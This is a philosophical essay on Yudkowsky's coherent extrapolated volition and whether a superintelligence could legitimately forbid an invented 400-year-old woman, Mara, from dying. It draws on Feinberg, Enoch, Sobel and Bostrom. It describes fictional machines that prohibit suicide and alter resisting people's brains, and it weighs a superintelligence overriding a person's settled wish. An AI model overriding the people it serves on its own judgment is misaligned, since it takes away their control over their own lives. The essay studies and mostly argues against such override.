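# Coherent extrapolated volition and the individual who wants to die

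## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and how it could forbid a death

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed for a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. The machine would do what humanity would want it to do if people were better informed and more reflective, and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) offers this as an answer to one part of a larger problem: which goal programmers should give such a machine if they knew how to give it a stable one but did not trust their own morality enough to impose it on everyone else.

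Nobody has built such a machine. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that he might drop the idea within a year, but he kept it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the explanatory website Arbital, reserves the goal for a very advanced machine whose builders are extremely confident that they can direct it. It advises against using the goal for a first attempt.

Most people want to live. If a superintelligence could end ageing and disease, and humanity's combined will favoured everyone's survival, a person who wanted to die might be unable to. Whether that could be legitimate depends partly on what CEV counts as a person's will.

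### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky begins with two boxes, A and B. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is for box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he asked for box A only to get the diamond.

Yudkowsky writes that a helper who knows where the diamond is could advise Fred to change his mind, open both boxes in front of him, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly and learn from it. These all respond to the same fact about what Fred wants but leave him with very different amounts of control, so knowing someone's volition does not settle what a helper may do with that knowledge.

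A person's actual wish is what she now says she wants or decides to do. Her extrapolated wish is what she would want if she knew more, thought longer and were more the person she wishes to be. People make small extrapolations every day. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would want it. The two wishes can differ because a person lacks facts, but she may also not have heard the arguments that would change her mind, or may misunderstand her own motives. In another Arbital example, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing that he does it out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would learn how much of it was bitterness towards people who wear them, and he would give up the campaign.

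### The definition and the initial dynamic

Yudkowsky put his 2004 definition in what he called poetic terms and then explained it clause by clause. He imagines people knowing more, which corrects mistakes like Fred's, and thinking faster, which gives them the benefit of reflection they have not had time for. He also imagines them being "more the people we wished we were". In another example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and believes he has a public-spirited reason, but in fact he hates Steve. Since Fred also holds that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, he imagines people having "grown up farther together", because human beings form their views in company, and a model of each person thinking alone would miss that.

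Under the rest of the definition, the machine should leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, and it should act only where extrapolated wishes cohere. Wishes cohere when many of them strongly agree and strong disagreement does not counter that agreement. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a simple majority vote. A desire enters a person's extrapolation only if she would want it to. The whole procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

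That last provision explains why Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, meaning the first procedure the programmers install, which may replace itself with something humanity prefers. It starts from humanity as a group and is meant to find out what arrangement people want. The answer might be a different machine, a legislature, a constitution, or no machine at all, in which case the system shuts itself down. A ban on dying could therefore arise without the programmers intending it, either because the initial dynamic acts on an agreement in favour of survival or because it installs a successor that contains the ban.

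### Mara

Mara is an invented person who is 400 years old and healthy, lives in a world without ageing, and has wanted to die for decades. This report uses her case to separate different questions about a settled wish to die. It is not a guide to a present-day suicidal crisis, in which distress or illness may be driving the wish and the person needs help and protection.

In case 1, Mara's actual wish is to die, but her extrapolated wish is to live. Perhaps she wrongly believes that nothing will ever interest her again. Her mistake resembles Fred's, but its consequences are much more serious.

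In case 2, extrapolation does not change Mara's wish. She would still want to die if she knew every relevant fact, had thought for many more years and understood her own motives clearly.

In case 3, her extrapolated wish is unsettled. Small differences in what she happened to learn or experience might tip her either way, which Yudkowsky would call spread. Or her wishes might defeat each other, so that she would want to die only while death was forbidden and would change her mind once it was allowed. He calls this muddle.

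What someone could say to Mara in defence of keeping her alive depends on the case. In case 1, a defender can appeal to her own will, or at least to a better-informed version of it. In case 2, the defender cannot appeal to her will and has to rely on what other people want or on a reason that does not depend on anyone's wishes. In case 3, the defender can point out that death is irreversible and that Mara has no settled extrapolated wish to die, but cannot claim that she really wants to live.

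### From wanting to live to having to live

Suppose that everyone in Mara's world except Mara wants to live. Anna wants Anna to live, and Ben wants Ben to live. A machine could satisfy both of them, and Mara too, by keeping Anna and Ben alive and letting Mara die. The same is true if ten billion more people each want to go on living, because none of those wishes is about Mara. Together, the wishes don't amount to a wish that everyone live, so the machine has no disagreement between Mara and the others to resolve.

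Compulsory survival, in which a person is kept alive against her wish to die, requires something more, which might be other people's preferences about her life. Ben may love Mara and want her to live. Strangers may regard any death as a loss to the world. An unsigned comment on Arbital's page objects to CEV partly on the ground that many people care about what happens in the world as well as in their own lives, and that such preferences almost always compete for resources. Mara's and Ben's preferences conflict more directly, because they cannot both get what they want no matter how rich her world is.

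The other possible ingredient is a general rule. Yudkowsky suggested that a pleasant future might have a small set of "universal background rules" that would work like laws of nature rather than legislation. His example of a rule now in force is that people age, weaken and die, and he wrote that he would prefer the diametric opposite. That could mean a world in which people need not die or one in which people do not die. In the second world, Mara would be unable to die, much as people today cannot walk through walls, and she would have no official to appeal to. People might support such a rule without any wish about Mara, perhaps because they fear that they would one day make a fatal mistake themselves. Yudkowsky was guessing at what a good world would contain, and he deliberately kept such rules out of the initial dynamic.

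So it matters exactly what the collective will favours. If people want that nobody dies, Mara has to live in all three cases. If they want that nobody is made to die, they want protection from killers, accidents and disease, and Mara can want that as well. Arbital's standard illustration of coherence is an agreement of the second kind. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want a runaway machine to turn them into paperclips, while never agreeing on pizza toppings, so the superintelligence should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. Agreement about the paperclips is agreement against being killed, which doesn't support keeping alive someone who wants to die.

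It does not guarantee that she can die either. In a world without ageing, she may not die unless the machine stops repairing her body, and a rule against making people die does not settle whether the machine should stop when she asks.

People might instead want everyone to be allowed to choose. Mara could then die in case 2, whichever of her wishes counts as the choice. In case 1, the answer depends on whether the choice belongs to Mara as she is or to the better-informed Mara who would want to live. In case 3, only her actual wish gives an answer.

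Nobody knows which of these humanity would want. Yudkowsky wrote that the initial dynamic takes into account "our wish to live, and our wish for freedom", but he did not rank them. He also discouraged guessing. On the mailing list where he and others discussed the proposal, anyone who wanted to argue about what CEV would produce first had to donate $10 to his institute for every 48 hours of arguing, though they could point out problems for free. The claim that a collective will would favour everyone's survival is therefore a supposition, and it raises the problem of what such a will could justify.

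### Two stories about protective machines

Yudkowsky knew that a machine could protect people too well. In the 2004 essay, he named two works of fiction as examples of what might happen if someone solved the technical problems of building a superintelligence but chose its goal badly. He thought it more likely that careless builders would kill everyone.

The older work is a story by Jack Williamson, *With Folded Hands*, which Astounding printed in 1947. In it, robots called humanoids follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". One of them tells Underhill, a dealer in older robots, that driving is too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids later take over nearly every human activity. They prohibit suicide, and they operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Yudkowsky complained that the robots protect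 life and prevent pain but care nothing for the other things people love, such as liberty.

The other work he named, *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, is a novel that Roger Williams wrote in 1994. He gave no separate reason for naming it, but it comes closer to Mara's situation. In Williams's summary, a programmer has forbidden his machine to let humans come to harm through its inaction. The machine makes everyone immortal. A woman named Caroline can have anything she wants except the sense that her life has meaning. She cannot permanently die, because the machine counts permanent death as harm and restores anyone who dies.

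In both stories one inventor wrote the rule. CEV would instead base the rule on humanity's wishes, including the wish for freedom that the humanoids ignore. That is a reason to expect a better outcome, but it doesn't guarantee one. If enough people strongly wanted nobody to die, Mara could still end up in Caroline's position.

### What legitimacy would require

A superintelligence of the kind that Yudkowsky describes could presumably keep Mara alive. The question of legitimacy is whether it would be entitled to.

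Yudkowsky wrote that "A CEV has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. Mara would therefore keep the right to think the machine is wrong, but it could still prevent her from dying. His main argument for CEV is that the people who might program it are ordinary and do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. I find nothing wrong with that as advice to programmers.

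 It gives them a reason not to impose their values on humanity, and it leaves open what humanity may impose on Mara.

The moral theory behind the proposal does not close the gap either. According to Arbital, when a person asks what is right, she is asking what her own extrapolation would favour. That gives Mara a reason to think she is mistaken about dying in case 1, but not in case 2. Her neighbours' extrapolations in case 2 may favour her survival, but then they and Mara mean different things by "right", and the theory does not bind her to their answer.

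Suppose the collective will favours everyone's survival, but Mara wants to die. Would the machine wrong her by keeping her alive, or could other people's agreement entitle it to do so? Would the answer change if, on full reflection, she would want to live?

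## What a person says she wants and what she would want if better informed

In case 1, a better-informed Mara would want to live, so anyone who defends keeping her alive can claim to be on her side. The strength of that claim depends on how much the machine had to change about the Mara who is asking to die to arrive at one who would want to live.

### Distance

Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's stated wish and her extrapolated one "distance". It measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At medium distance, she would find it obvious, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, she would not understand the wish at all, so it would not outrage her.

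Case 1 can arise at any of these distances. Mara may want to die because she believes her oldest friend was lost on a voyage, when in fact he is on his way home. Or she may be sure that nothing will interest her again, and would discover she is wrong only after twenty years of studying mathematics, which she has never tried. Or the Mara who wants to live may have a mind so much larger than the present Mara's that nobody could explain her reasons to the present Mara.

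If the friend is alive, the machine hardly needs to override her. It can tell her so, just as a helper could open both boxes in front of Fred, and she will stop wanting to die. At most, it has to hold her back until she hears the news. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) uses a similar example, loosely based on one of John Stuart Mill's, in which you are about to walk onto an unsafe bridge and someone who doesn't share your language restrains you because the interpreter hasn't arrived yet. Few people would object to that.

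The difficulty is that the machine has to override Mara only when she has listened to its explanation and is not persuaded, and in most of those cases the better-informed Mara is very different from the one who is asking. Yudkowsky saw a similar difficulty for humanity as a whole. He could imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he would want a comprehensible reason for doing so, because otherwise he would find it hard to remember why he cared. Mara could say the same about a very different version of herself.

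It also matters how the machine reaches its conclusion. Arbital separates valid arguments from things that merely change a person's mind, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. On this account, a pill could change what you thought was right without changing what was right. Likewise, a drug that made Mara cheerful might leave her wanting to live without showing that she had been mistaken before. The machine could not fairly call this new wish what she would want if she knew more.

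### The friend and the genie

Yudkowsky thinks a human helping another human should not go beyond short distance. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the helper should accept his answer. Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes, though, that society makes exceptions for parents and children, and he calls these exceptions dangerous.

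He then says that genies need different precautions from humans. In this version, Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. Someone gives him a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, and Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders. If the genie obeys and Fred dies, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting him.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why humans should take no for an answer from one another. People are too unreliable at working out what others would want, and evolution has made them too eager to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. Neither reason would apply to a superintelligence that modelled Mara accurately and had no urge to meddle. If there were no other reason to accept her refusal, the machine could ignore it and keep her alive.

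But suppose one of Mara's friends were an excellent judge of character who never meddled, and he was right that she would come to want to live. Most of us would still think it wrong for him to confine her for the next thousand years. His reliability is a good reason to listen to his advice, but it doesn't give him the right to decide for her.

Fred's dangerous wish is also a poor match for Mara's. He doesn't understand what he is asking for, and if it kills him, death isn't what he wished for. This makes the comparison with murder plausible. In a similar example on Arbital, a friend asks for juice without knowing that it would harm her, with the proviso that she isn't trying to come to harm. Mara knows that she is asking for death, although in case 1 she makes a real mistake about what she would be giving up.

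The machine's power also matters because, unlike a friend who argues with Mara, a machine that repairs every body in her world controls the rest of her life. I think Yudkowsky is right that a genie needs different precautions, but some of them should limit what it may do to a person who has understood the warning.

He does offer one more idea that seems to favour the defender. Distant selves, in his view, deserve more trust when they warn against something than when they recommend it. If our far-future selves were likely to attach a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. A distant Mara who shouts "stop" should accordingly be heard. (Yudkowsky put this among his rules about influence, which he had demoted by the end of the same essay to features that a good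 future might have, and which the initial dynamic might or might not contain.)

Yudkowsky's distinction supports interrupting Mara better than it supports forcing her to survive. A "stop" that lasts one afternoon is only a warning. Over centuries it becomes an instruction to keep repairing her body and refusing her, which is much closer to the kind of specific, positive direction that Yudkowsky would not accept from an incomprehensible self.

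### Choices that are not voluntary enough

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different test for when others may step in, based on how voluntary the person's choice is. As Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that preventing harm to oneself is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition when the choice is less than substantially voluntary, and never a good reason when it is voluntary enough. This view, called soft paternalism, protects a person only from acts that are not fully her own. Feinberg opposed hard paternalism, which would also protect her from the harm she voluntarily chooses.

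Present-day suicide prevention looks like a strong case for intervening even on the soft view. *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the usual grounds for suspecting that the person's judgment or will is impaired. She may be acting on impulse, her present suffering may overwhelm her, or depression may prevent her from appreciating her reasons to go on living.

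Mara has wanted to die for decades and she is healthy, so these grounds don't apply to her. In case 1, however, she mistakenly believes that her friend is dead, and Feinberg counted ignorance and mistaken belief among the things that can make a choice less voluntary. He also demanded more voluntariness when the harm was graver and harder to undo. Death can't be undone, so a soft paternalist could reasonably stop Mara while someone tells her that her friend is alive.

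It is harder to say whether she is still choosing involuntarily once she has heard everything she can understand and has disagreed. If a choice were involuntary whenever the person would want something different on full reflection, hardly anyone would ever have chosen anything voluntarily. People marry, emigrate and take up careers without knowing all the facts or hearing all the arguments, and many would have chosen differently if they had. Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough, so Mara could meet his standard in case 1 even if her choice is wrong.

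So a soft paternalist considers how Mara is choosing now, while CEV depends on what an improved Mara would choose. The two tests can also give different answers when the extrapolated wish is to die. Someone with that wish might ask for death tonight in a panic, and a soft paternalist would have good reason to stop him.

### How often a wish to die passes

There is good evidence that many people who come close to suicide do not later die that way. *Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition of Self-Harm* (Owens, Horrocks and House, 2002) reviewed 90 studies that followed people after an episode of self-harm. In the median study, about 16% harmed themselves again without dying within a year, and about 2% died by suicide. In studies that lasted more than nine years, around 7% died by suicide. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition* (Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell, 2014)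 covered 177 studies and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within one year and 3.9% within five. These rates are many times higher than in the general population, which is why people need care after a crisis.

Deaths are only an indirect measure of wishes, however. Not everyone who self-harms wants to die, and a person may survive for years and still want to die. Briggs, Ward and Kenny (2021), in *The 'Wish to Die' in Later Life*, studied the wish itself, using a survey of 8,174 people in Ireland aged 50 and over. Of these, 3.5% said that in the past month they had felt they would rather be dead. Two years later, 72% of that group no longer said so. Depression and loneliness had also become less common among them.

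In terminal illness the change can be much faster. Chochinov and colleagues (1999), in *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The largest change in a patient's rating averaged 33 millimetres within 12 hours and 68 millimetres within 30 days. The ratings varied with depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general sense of well-being, some of which doctors can treat.

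This is a strong reason to protect someone in a crisis. It supports Feinberg's suspicion that a wish formed in distress may not be the person's own in the sense that matters, and gives her realistic hope that the wish will pass.

We can learn much less from it about Mara. The researchers studied people who had recently harmed themselves, who were dying, or who had reported wishing to die in the past month, and followed them for anywhere from hours to about a decade. If most wishes to die fade within a few years, one that has lasted for decades is an exception, and the rate at which the others faded is a poor guide to whether hers will. In the Irish survey, 28% still reported the wish after two years.

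The length of time removes one reason to doubt Mara, which is that she may feel differently next week. It doesn't prove that she is right, since a person can believe something false for two hundred years.

### Having the last word

Even if Mara's choice is voluntary enough, the defender may still say that a better-informed Mara would consent to the machine keeping her alive. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. The standard example is a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. She can't consent, but she would if she were awake, and that seems to make the transfusion permissible.

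Enoch sets out two worries about hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless someone uses it. The second is that hypothetical consent may add nothing to the reasons behind it. The patient would agree to treatment because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. If those are good reasons to treat her, the doctor could act on them directly.

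The second worry is serious in case 1. If the better-informed Mara would want to live because some mathematics would fascinate her, then perhaps the machine is keeping her alive for the sake of the mathematics, and appealing to her will adds nothing. The machine would be acting for her good against her wishes, which is hard paternalism.

Enoch has a partial answer. The doctor doesn't need to know why the patient would agree. She might fear death, enjoy life, or want to finish a philosophy paper, and he could treat her in each case, so her agreement seems to matter in its own right. Enoch suggests that this answer suits conditions such as being awake, or knowing that the bridge is unsafe, better than it suits the condition of being rational. Asking what a rational person would agree to may already involve asking what reasons there are. CEV uses both sorts of condition. When the machine corrects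 Mara's factual beliefs, her case is similar to the bridge case. When it also gives her reasoning far better than any human's, the claim that it is following her will becomes weaker.

Enoch then compares patients who would refuse the transfusion. One is afraid of needles. Another is a Christian Scientist whose religion, as Enoch describes it, forbids the procedure. Their desires to avoid it may be equally strong, but the first patient may regard his fear as a nuisance he would gladly lose, while the second identifies with her religion and builds her life around it. Enoch thinks that treating her is an assault on her self in a way that treating the frightened patient isn't.

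Enoch explains the difference by separating two things people value in autonomy. Non-alienation means living by your own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the last word. His example of sovereignty is a family dinner where his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He has no deep commitment to salt, but he says that it's his body and his life, and that if she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy.

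Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation. If a patient is unconscious, the best way to respect her commitments may be to ask what she would have said. It can't serve sovereignty, because if the decision is Enoch's and he has made it, what he would have decided under different conditions doesn't matter. Sovereignty leaves a little room for correction. Someone who fixes an obvious slip in a composer's score may be respecting her authority over it. If she insists that it isn't a slip, he can still try to convince her, and he might even change the score out of loyalty to her deeper aims, but he can't claim to be respecting her sovereignty. This is very close to Yudkowsky's rule about Fred, but Enoch's reason for it doesn't depend on anyone being unreliable.

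The implications for Mara depend partly on how she regards her wish to die. She may want to be rid of it, as the frightened patient wants to be rid of his fear. Keeping her alive would then be compatible with her deeper commitments, though it would still override her decision. Or she may have come to see a finished life as the right kind of life for her, and have arranged her friendships and work around that idea. The machine would then override both her decision and her deepest commitment.

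In case 1 she would give up the commitment if she knew more, but a mistaken commitment can still be central to who someone is. Enoch stipulates that the Christian Scientist would not hold her religion if she were fully rational, and he finds that the difference between her and the frightened patient remains.

Enoch does not claim that autonomy always takes priority. He is unsure whether a doctor may treat the conscious patients who refuse, and he thinks it may be permissible to treat the one who fears needles. A life is also worth far more than a low-salt dinner. That is the best argument for overriding Mara, and it is a serious one. But after a transfusion, the patient goes back to running her life, whereas the machine would have to keep Mara alive against her will every day for as long as she disagreed.

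Enoch also writes, in a later article, that autonomy makes a life better, other things being equal. So if the machine predicts that Mara's future would be good, it has to lower its estimate of how good that future would be for her, because she did not choose it.

Enoch is much firmer about politics. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deep commitments but gave them no say would still be a dictatorship, and he calls accounts that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A machine that decides who may die has political authority. An accurate prediction of what Mara would accept might count in favour of its rule, but would not make that rule legitimate.

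I think Mara's extrapolated wish entitles the machine to interrupt her, tell her what she doesn't know, and make sure her choice is voluntary enough (who should check this, and how, is a separate question), but not to hold her once she understands and still disagrees. Anyone who wants to justify holding her then needs a reason that doesn't come from her will, as in case 2.

### An adviser who might prefer her dead

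Some moral philosophers also appeal to a better-informed self like Mara's. On what Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Henry Sidgwick suggested such accounts, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that a perfected self, used to a far richer existence, might judge that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

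The objection reverses case 1. Suppose Ben is content and wants to live, but his perfected self pities him and would want him to die. Nobody would think the machine should be allowed to kill Ben on that advice. Yet if an extrapolated wish to live is enough to override Mara, it is hard to see why an extrapolated wish to die would not be enough to override Ben. The defender can answer that death is irreversible and survival is not. That may be a good reason to treat Ben and Mara differently, but it would apply to Mara whatever her extrapolated self wanted.

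The idealisation that worries Sobel can also produce a misleading wish to live. Murphy (1999) quotes his remark that the limitations it removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Suppose that Mara is tired of life because she has lived for 400 years with a human memory and human curiosity. An adviser with a vastly greater mind might find eternity delightful, but Mara would be living it with a human mind.

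A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Sobel's objections to CEV, tried to answer this objection. The commenter argued that an adviser who found the human condition so poor would recommend raising the person to its own level rather than death, and that this must be possible if the machine has already created the adviser. Ben would then not be killed, but he would be given a new mind, which he didn't ask for either.

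Yudkowsky's reply in the same discussion is better. He traced the problem to the habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to one's current position, with losses typically hurting about twice as much as equal gains please. An adviser in a far better position would therefore see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. He proposed removing that habit and giving the adviser an accurate model of how the original person would experience each possible life. The adviser would then judge Mara's future by how Mara would experience it.

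He also denied that the right judgment about a life is always the one you would make after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. Similarly, if the machine kept Mara alive until she became someone who was glad of it, her gladness alone would not show that she had been wrong when she asked to die.

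Other philosophers have asked how closely an adviser must resemble the person being advised. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the similar intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. Loeb (1995) considers an adviser who has perfect knowledge but keeps the person's own underlying motives. He finds the idea appealing but goes on to reject full-information theories.

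Such limits make the adviser more believable as a version of Mara, and they also let it overrule fewer of her wishes. An adviser with Mara's motives and more facts can correct her about the friend on the voyage, and perhaps about the mathematics, but it can't add a love of endless life that she has never had.

### When reflection gives no answer

In case 3, Mara's extrapolated wish is unsettled, so the machine has no better-informed wish to follow. Yudkowsky insisted that it must not invent one. He called it "a huge no-no" to force a confident answer out of an inadequate procedure.

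For one person, his advice to leave options open until people have decided could mean keeping Mara alive, because death would close off everything she might still do. It could also mean waiting for Mara to decide. But if she decides to die, the machine can't go on forbidding her on the ground that it is waiting. At some point its refusal becomes a decision it has made for her. Irreversibility can therefore justify delay more easily than it can justify a permanent ban.

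Suppose that her wish shows spread, and that she would want to live in 70% of the futures the machine can foresee. The figure is worth telling her, but it does not show that she really wants to live. She has also learned and reflected in the other 30%, and there is no reason to regard the majority as the true Mara. Which version of herself she becomes may depend on choices she has not yet made.

Feinberg's test does not require an extrapolated wish. Mara's choice can be informed and calm even though a different book or friend might have led her to choose differently, as with most people's choice of profession. On Enoch's account, she may have no deep commitment, to living or to dying, for the machine to protect. Sovereignty would then be the part of autonomy still at stake, and it supports following her actual wish.

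If Mara's wishes are muddled, so that she wants to die only while death is forbidden, a ban would keep the wish going. Permission might end it, but the machine would have to be very sure of that prediction, because Mara could die if it were wrong. Arbital discusses a milder muddle, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion is to let him choose his own toppings and only make sure that the pizza is safe to eat. That works because he certainly wants to stay safe, but the machine can't assume the same about Mara.

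## How one person's wish is weighed against everyone else's

In case 2, Mara would still want to die on full reflection. CEV takes that wish into account, along with the extrapolated wishes of everyone else alive. Yudkowsky never wrote a formula for combining them. He set out some rough rules in 2004, and the later account on Arbital adds a comparison with a parliament. Neither gives a person a veto, even over what happens to her own life.

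### Spread, muddle and coherence

The 2004 rules start with how clear each person's extrapolated wish is. Spread (unpredictability) and muddle (self-contradiction) both make a wish less clear, and Mara's wish in case 3 may have either.

Coherence rises as more people actively agree on a wish and falls as more actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less. It also rises when people back the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He added that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

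By these standards, Mara's opposition to a ban on dying carries about as much weight in case 2 as one person's can, because it is clear and she has thought about it for decades. In case 3, spread or muddle weakens it. In case 1, she may not count as an opponent, because the machine weighs extrapolated wishes and her extrapolated wish is to live. Her actual wish still has some weight there, since Yudkowsky wrote that a person's decision of the moment "does count for something" in her extrapolated volition, but that the predictable horror of her future self may outweigh it.

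Yudkowsky's reason for expecting people's wishes to cohere should worry Mara, who wants to die. He argued that hatreds cancel out, as when Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up like the photons in a laser. If he is right, Mara has less to fear from malice. But the people who want to keep her alive would mostly want it because they love her or value life in general, and those wishes would add up too.

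### Preventing a death or steering a life

Yudkowsky uses "influence" to mean what the machine does to pursue goals on which people's wishes cohere. The machine needs less agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible futures than to steer humanity into one. A modest agreement might be enough to stop a plague, but not to make everyone take up the violin. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no".

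A ban on chosen deaths prevents something, as stopping a plague does, but it also decides that no life will ever end. If the ban is described in the second way, the machine is steering billions of people into a single outcome, which would require very wide agreement.

One way to choose between the descriptions is to take the talk of slices literally and compare how many possible futures each one covers. The futures in which Mara dies next Tuesday are a narrow slice, so preventing that one death would need little agreement. But the ban would require the machine to steer the world into an extremely narrow slice, the futures in which nobody chooses to die. If each of 8 billion people, left alone, independently had a one-in-a-million chance of ever choosing to die after long reflection, about 8,000 would do so. The chance that nobody would is roughly e^−8,000, a decimal with more than 3,400 zeros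 after the point.

The machine would therefore need almost everyone's agreement to impose the ban, but very little to stop any one of the deaths it covers. If it stopped each person as she came forward, it would end up enforcing the ban without the agreement the ban requires. So if the rule is to restrain the machine at all, it has to apply to the whole policy rather than to one death at a time.

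Mara can also invoke the rule. The machine keeps her alive by repairing her body, and she wants it to stop. That is a "no", which Yudkowsky wanted the initial dynamic to listen for carefully. But "don't let her die" is also a "no". Since both sides can phrase their demands as refusals, the rule can't decide between them.

If neither side prevails, whether Mara lives depends on what the machine does by default. If it repairs every body unless people coherently want it to stop, she stays alive even though the ban was defeated. If it repairs only people who want repair, defeating the ban is enough to let her die. The 2004 rules don't specify the default.

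### How the rules became optional

These rules may not apply, however. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been confusing a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a pleasant world to live in. Rules that tie influence to the degree of agreement tend to produce compromises, and he feared that compromise at the start would make it too hard for people to move away from the programmers' first design. He wrote that he would want to live in a world that required compromise over rules, but not over the rules for making rules. He concluded that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

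That is why he demoted the rules about coherence and influence. He would keep them in the initial dynamic only if they did not block the move to something better. He also chose not to write any rights into that dynamic in advance.

A large majority might replace the weighing procedure, which could help or hurt Mara. The new procedure might let each person decide whether to die, or it might give Mara's strong feelings no extra weight. Yudkowsky offers a general reassurance about bad outcomes: "If we scream, the rules change". But "we" means humanity, and Mara may be the only person who objects.

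He also made two guesses about what humanity would choose. One was the small set of background rules, which he thought people should be able to learn in a reasonable time and use to predict their world. A preference for simple rules could count against Mara, even though it might seem to favor people who want to be left alone. "Nobody dies" is short and predictable. A rule that lets people die if they are well informed, have wanted it for many years and are under no pressure is longer, and someone has to apply it.

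Yudkowsky's other guess is more favourable to a healthy woman who wants to die. He thought people would want the machine to give civilisation "emergency first aid" but not to do humanity's work or decide its future. Curing diseases could count as first aid, but it is hard to see how refusing her request to die, century after century, could.

A drawback of first aid for Mara is that the machine can give it based on a rough estimate. Yudkowsky suggested that the machine might predict a population's wishes much more reliably than one person's. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something, and that might be enough for it to write its own successor. He acknowledged that a solution good enough for the statistical aggregate might not match any individual's best decision. The machine could therefore be nearly certain what humanity wanted done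 about death but much less certain what Mara wanted.

### Pizza toppings and juice

Arbital advises leaving people alone where their wishes fail to cohere, as with pizza toppings. If people would still be deeply divided, after full reflection, about whether anyone should be free to die, the machine should presumably not impose a ban.

A defender of the ban might object, correctly, that leaving people alone isn't neutral. Wishes about toppings can differ without conflicting, since one person can have onions while another has mushrooms. But if half of humanity strongly wanted nobody to eat onions, leaving people alone would favor those who like onions. In the same way, leaving Mara alone gives her what she wants and gives Ben nothing. This still doesn't justify the ban, because on Arbital's account the machine needs coherence before it may impose something on people, and it doesn't have coherence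 if people are deeply divided.

Arbital also gives an example of conflicting wishes, in which two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. He should look for a kind that both would like. If there isn't one, he should find a kind that one likes and the other is indifferent to, and perhaps toss a coin to decide who gets the kind they like.

The helper would first look for something Mara and Ben could both accept, such as a long wait or a few more years together. If there were no such option, the helper would have to ask how much each of them cares. Mara's whole future is at stake, and Ben may be facing severe grief, so neither is indifferent. The juice example offers little guidance after that, and none about what to do when eight billion people on Ben's side each care a little.

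### A parliament with limited influence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the comparison with a parliament for a different problem: how someone should act if she doesn't know which moral theory is correct (*Moral uncertainty*, 2009). He imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote. A theory's delegates, even if few, can still win on an issue that is extremely important under their theory by giving up influence on other issues. If she were 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in utilitarianism, she might live almost entirely for herself but give part of her income to research on existential risks.

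Bostrom also has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. This makes every vote worth bargaining for, which stops a bare majority from having all the power. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour making each option's chance of winning actually proportional to its votes.

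Newberry and Ord illustrate why stakes should matter with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The view she finds most plausible, at 40%, is that only human welfare counts. On that view she should choose the pie, which she would enjoy most, but little more than her enjoyment of dinner is at stake. The decision is far more serious on the other views, which give weight to animals or forbid pork, so intuitively those views should have more influence on it.

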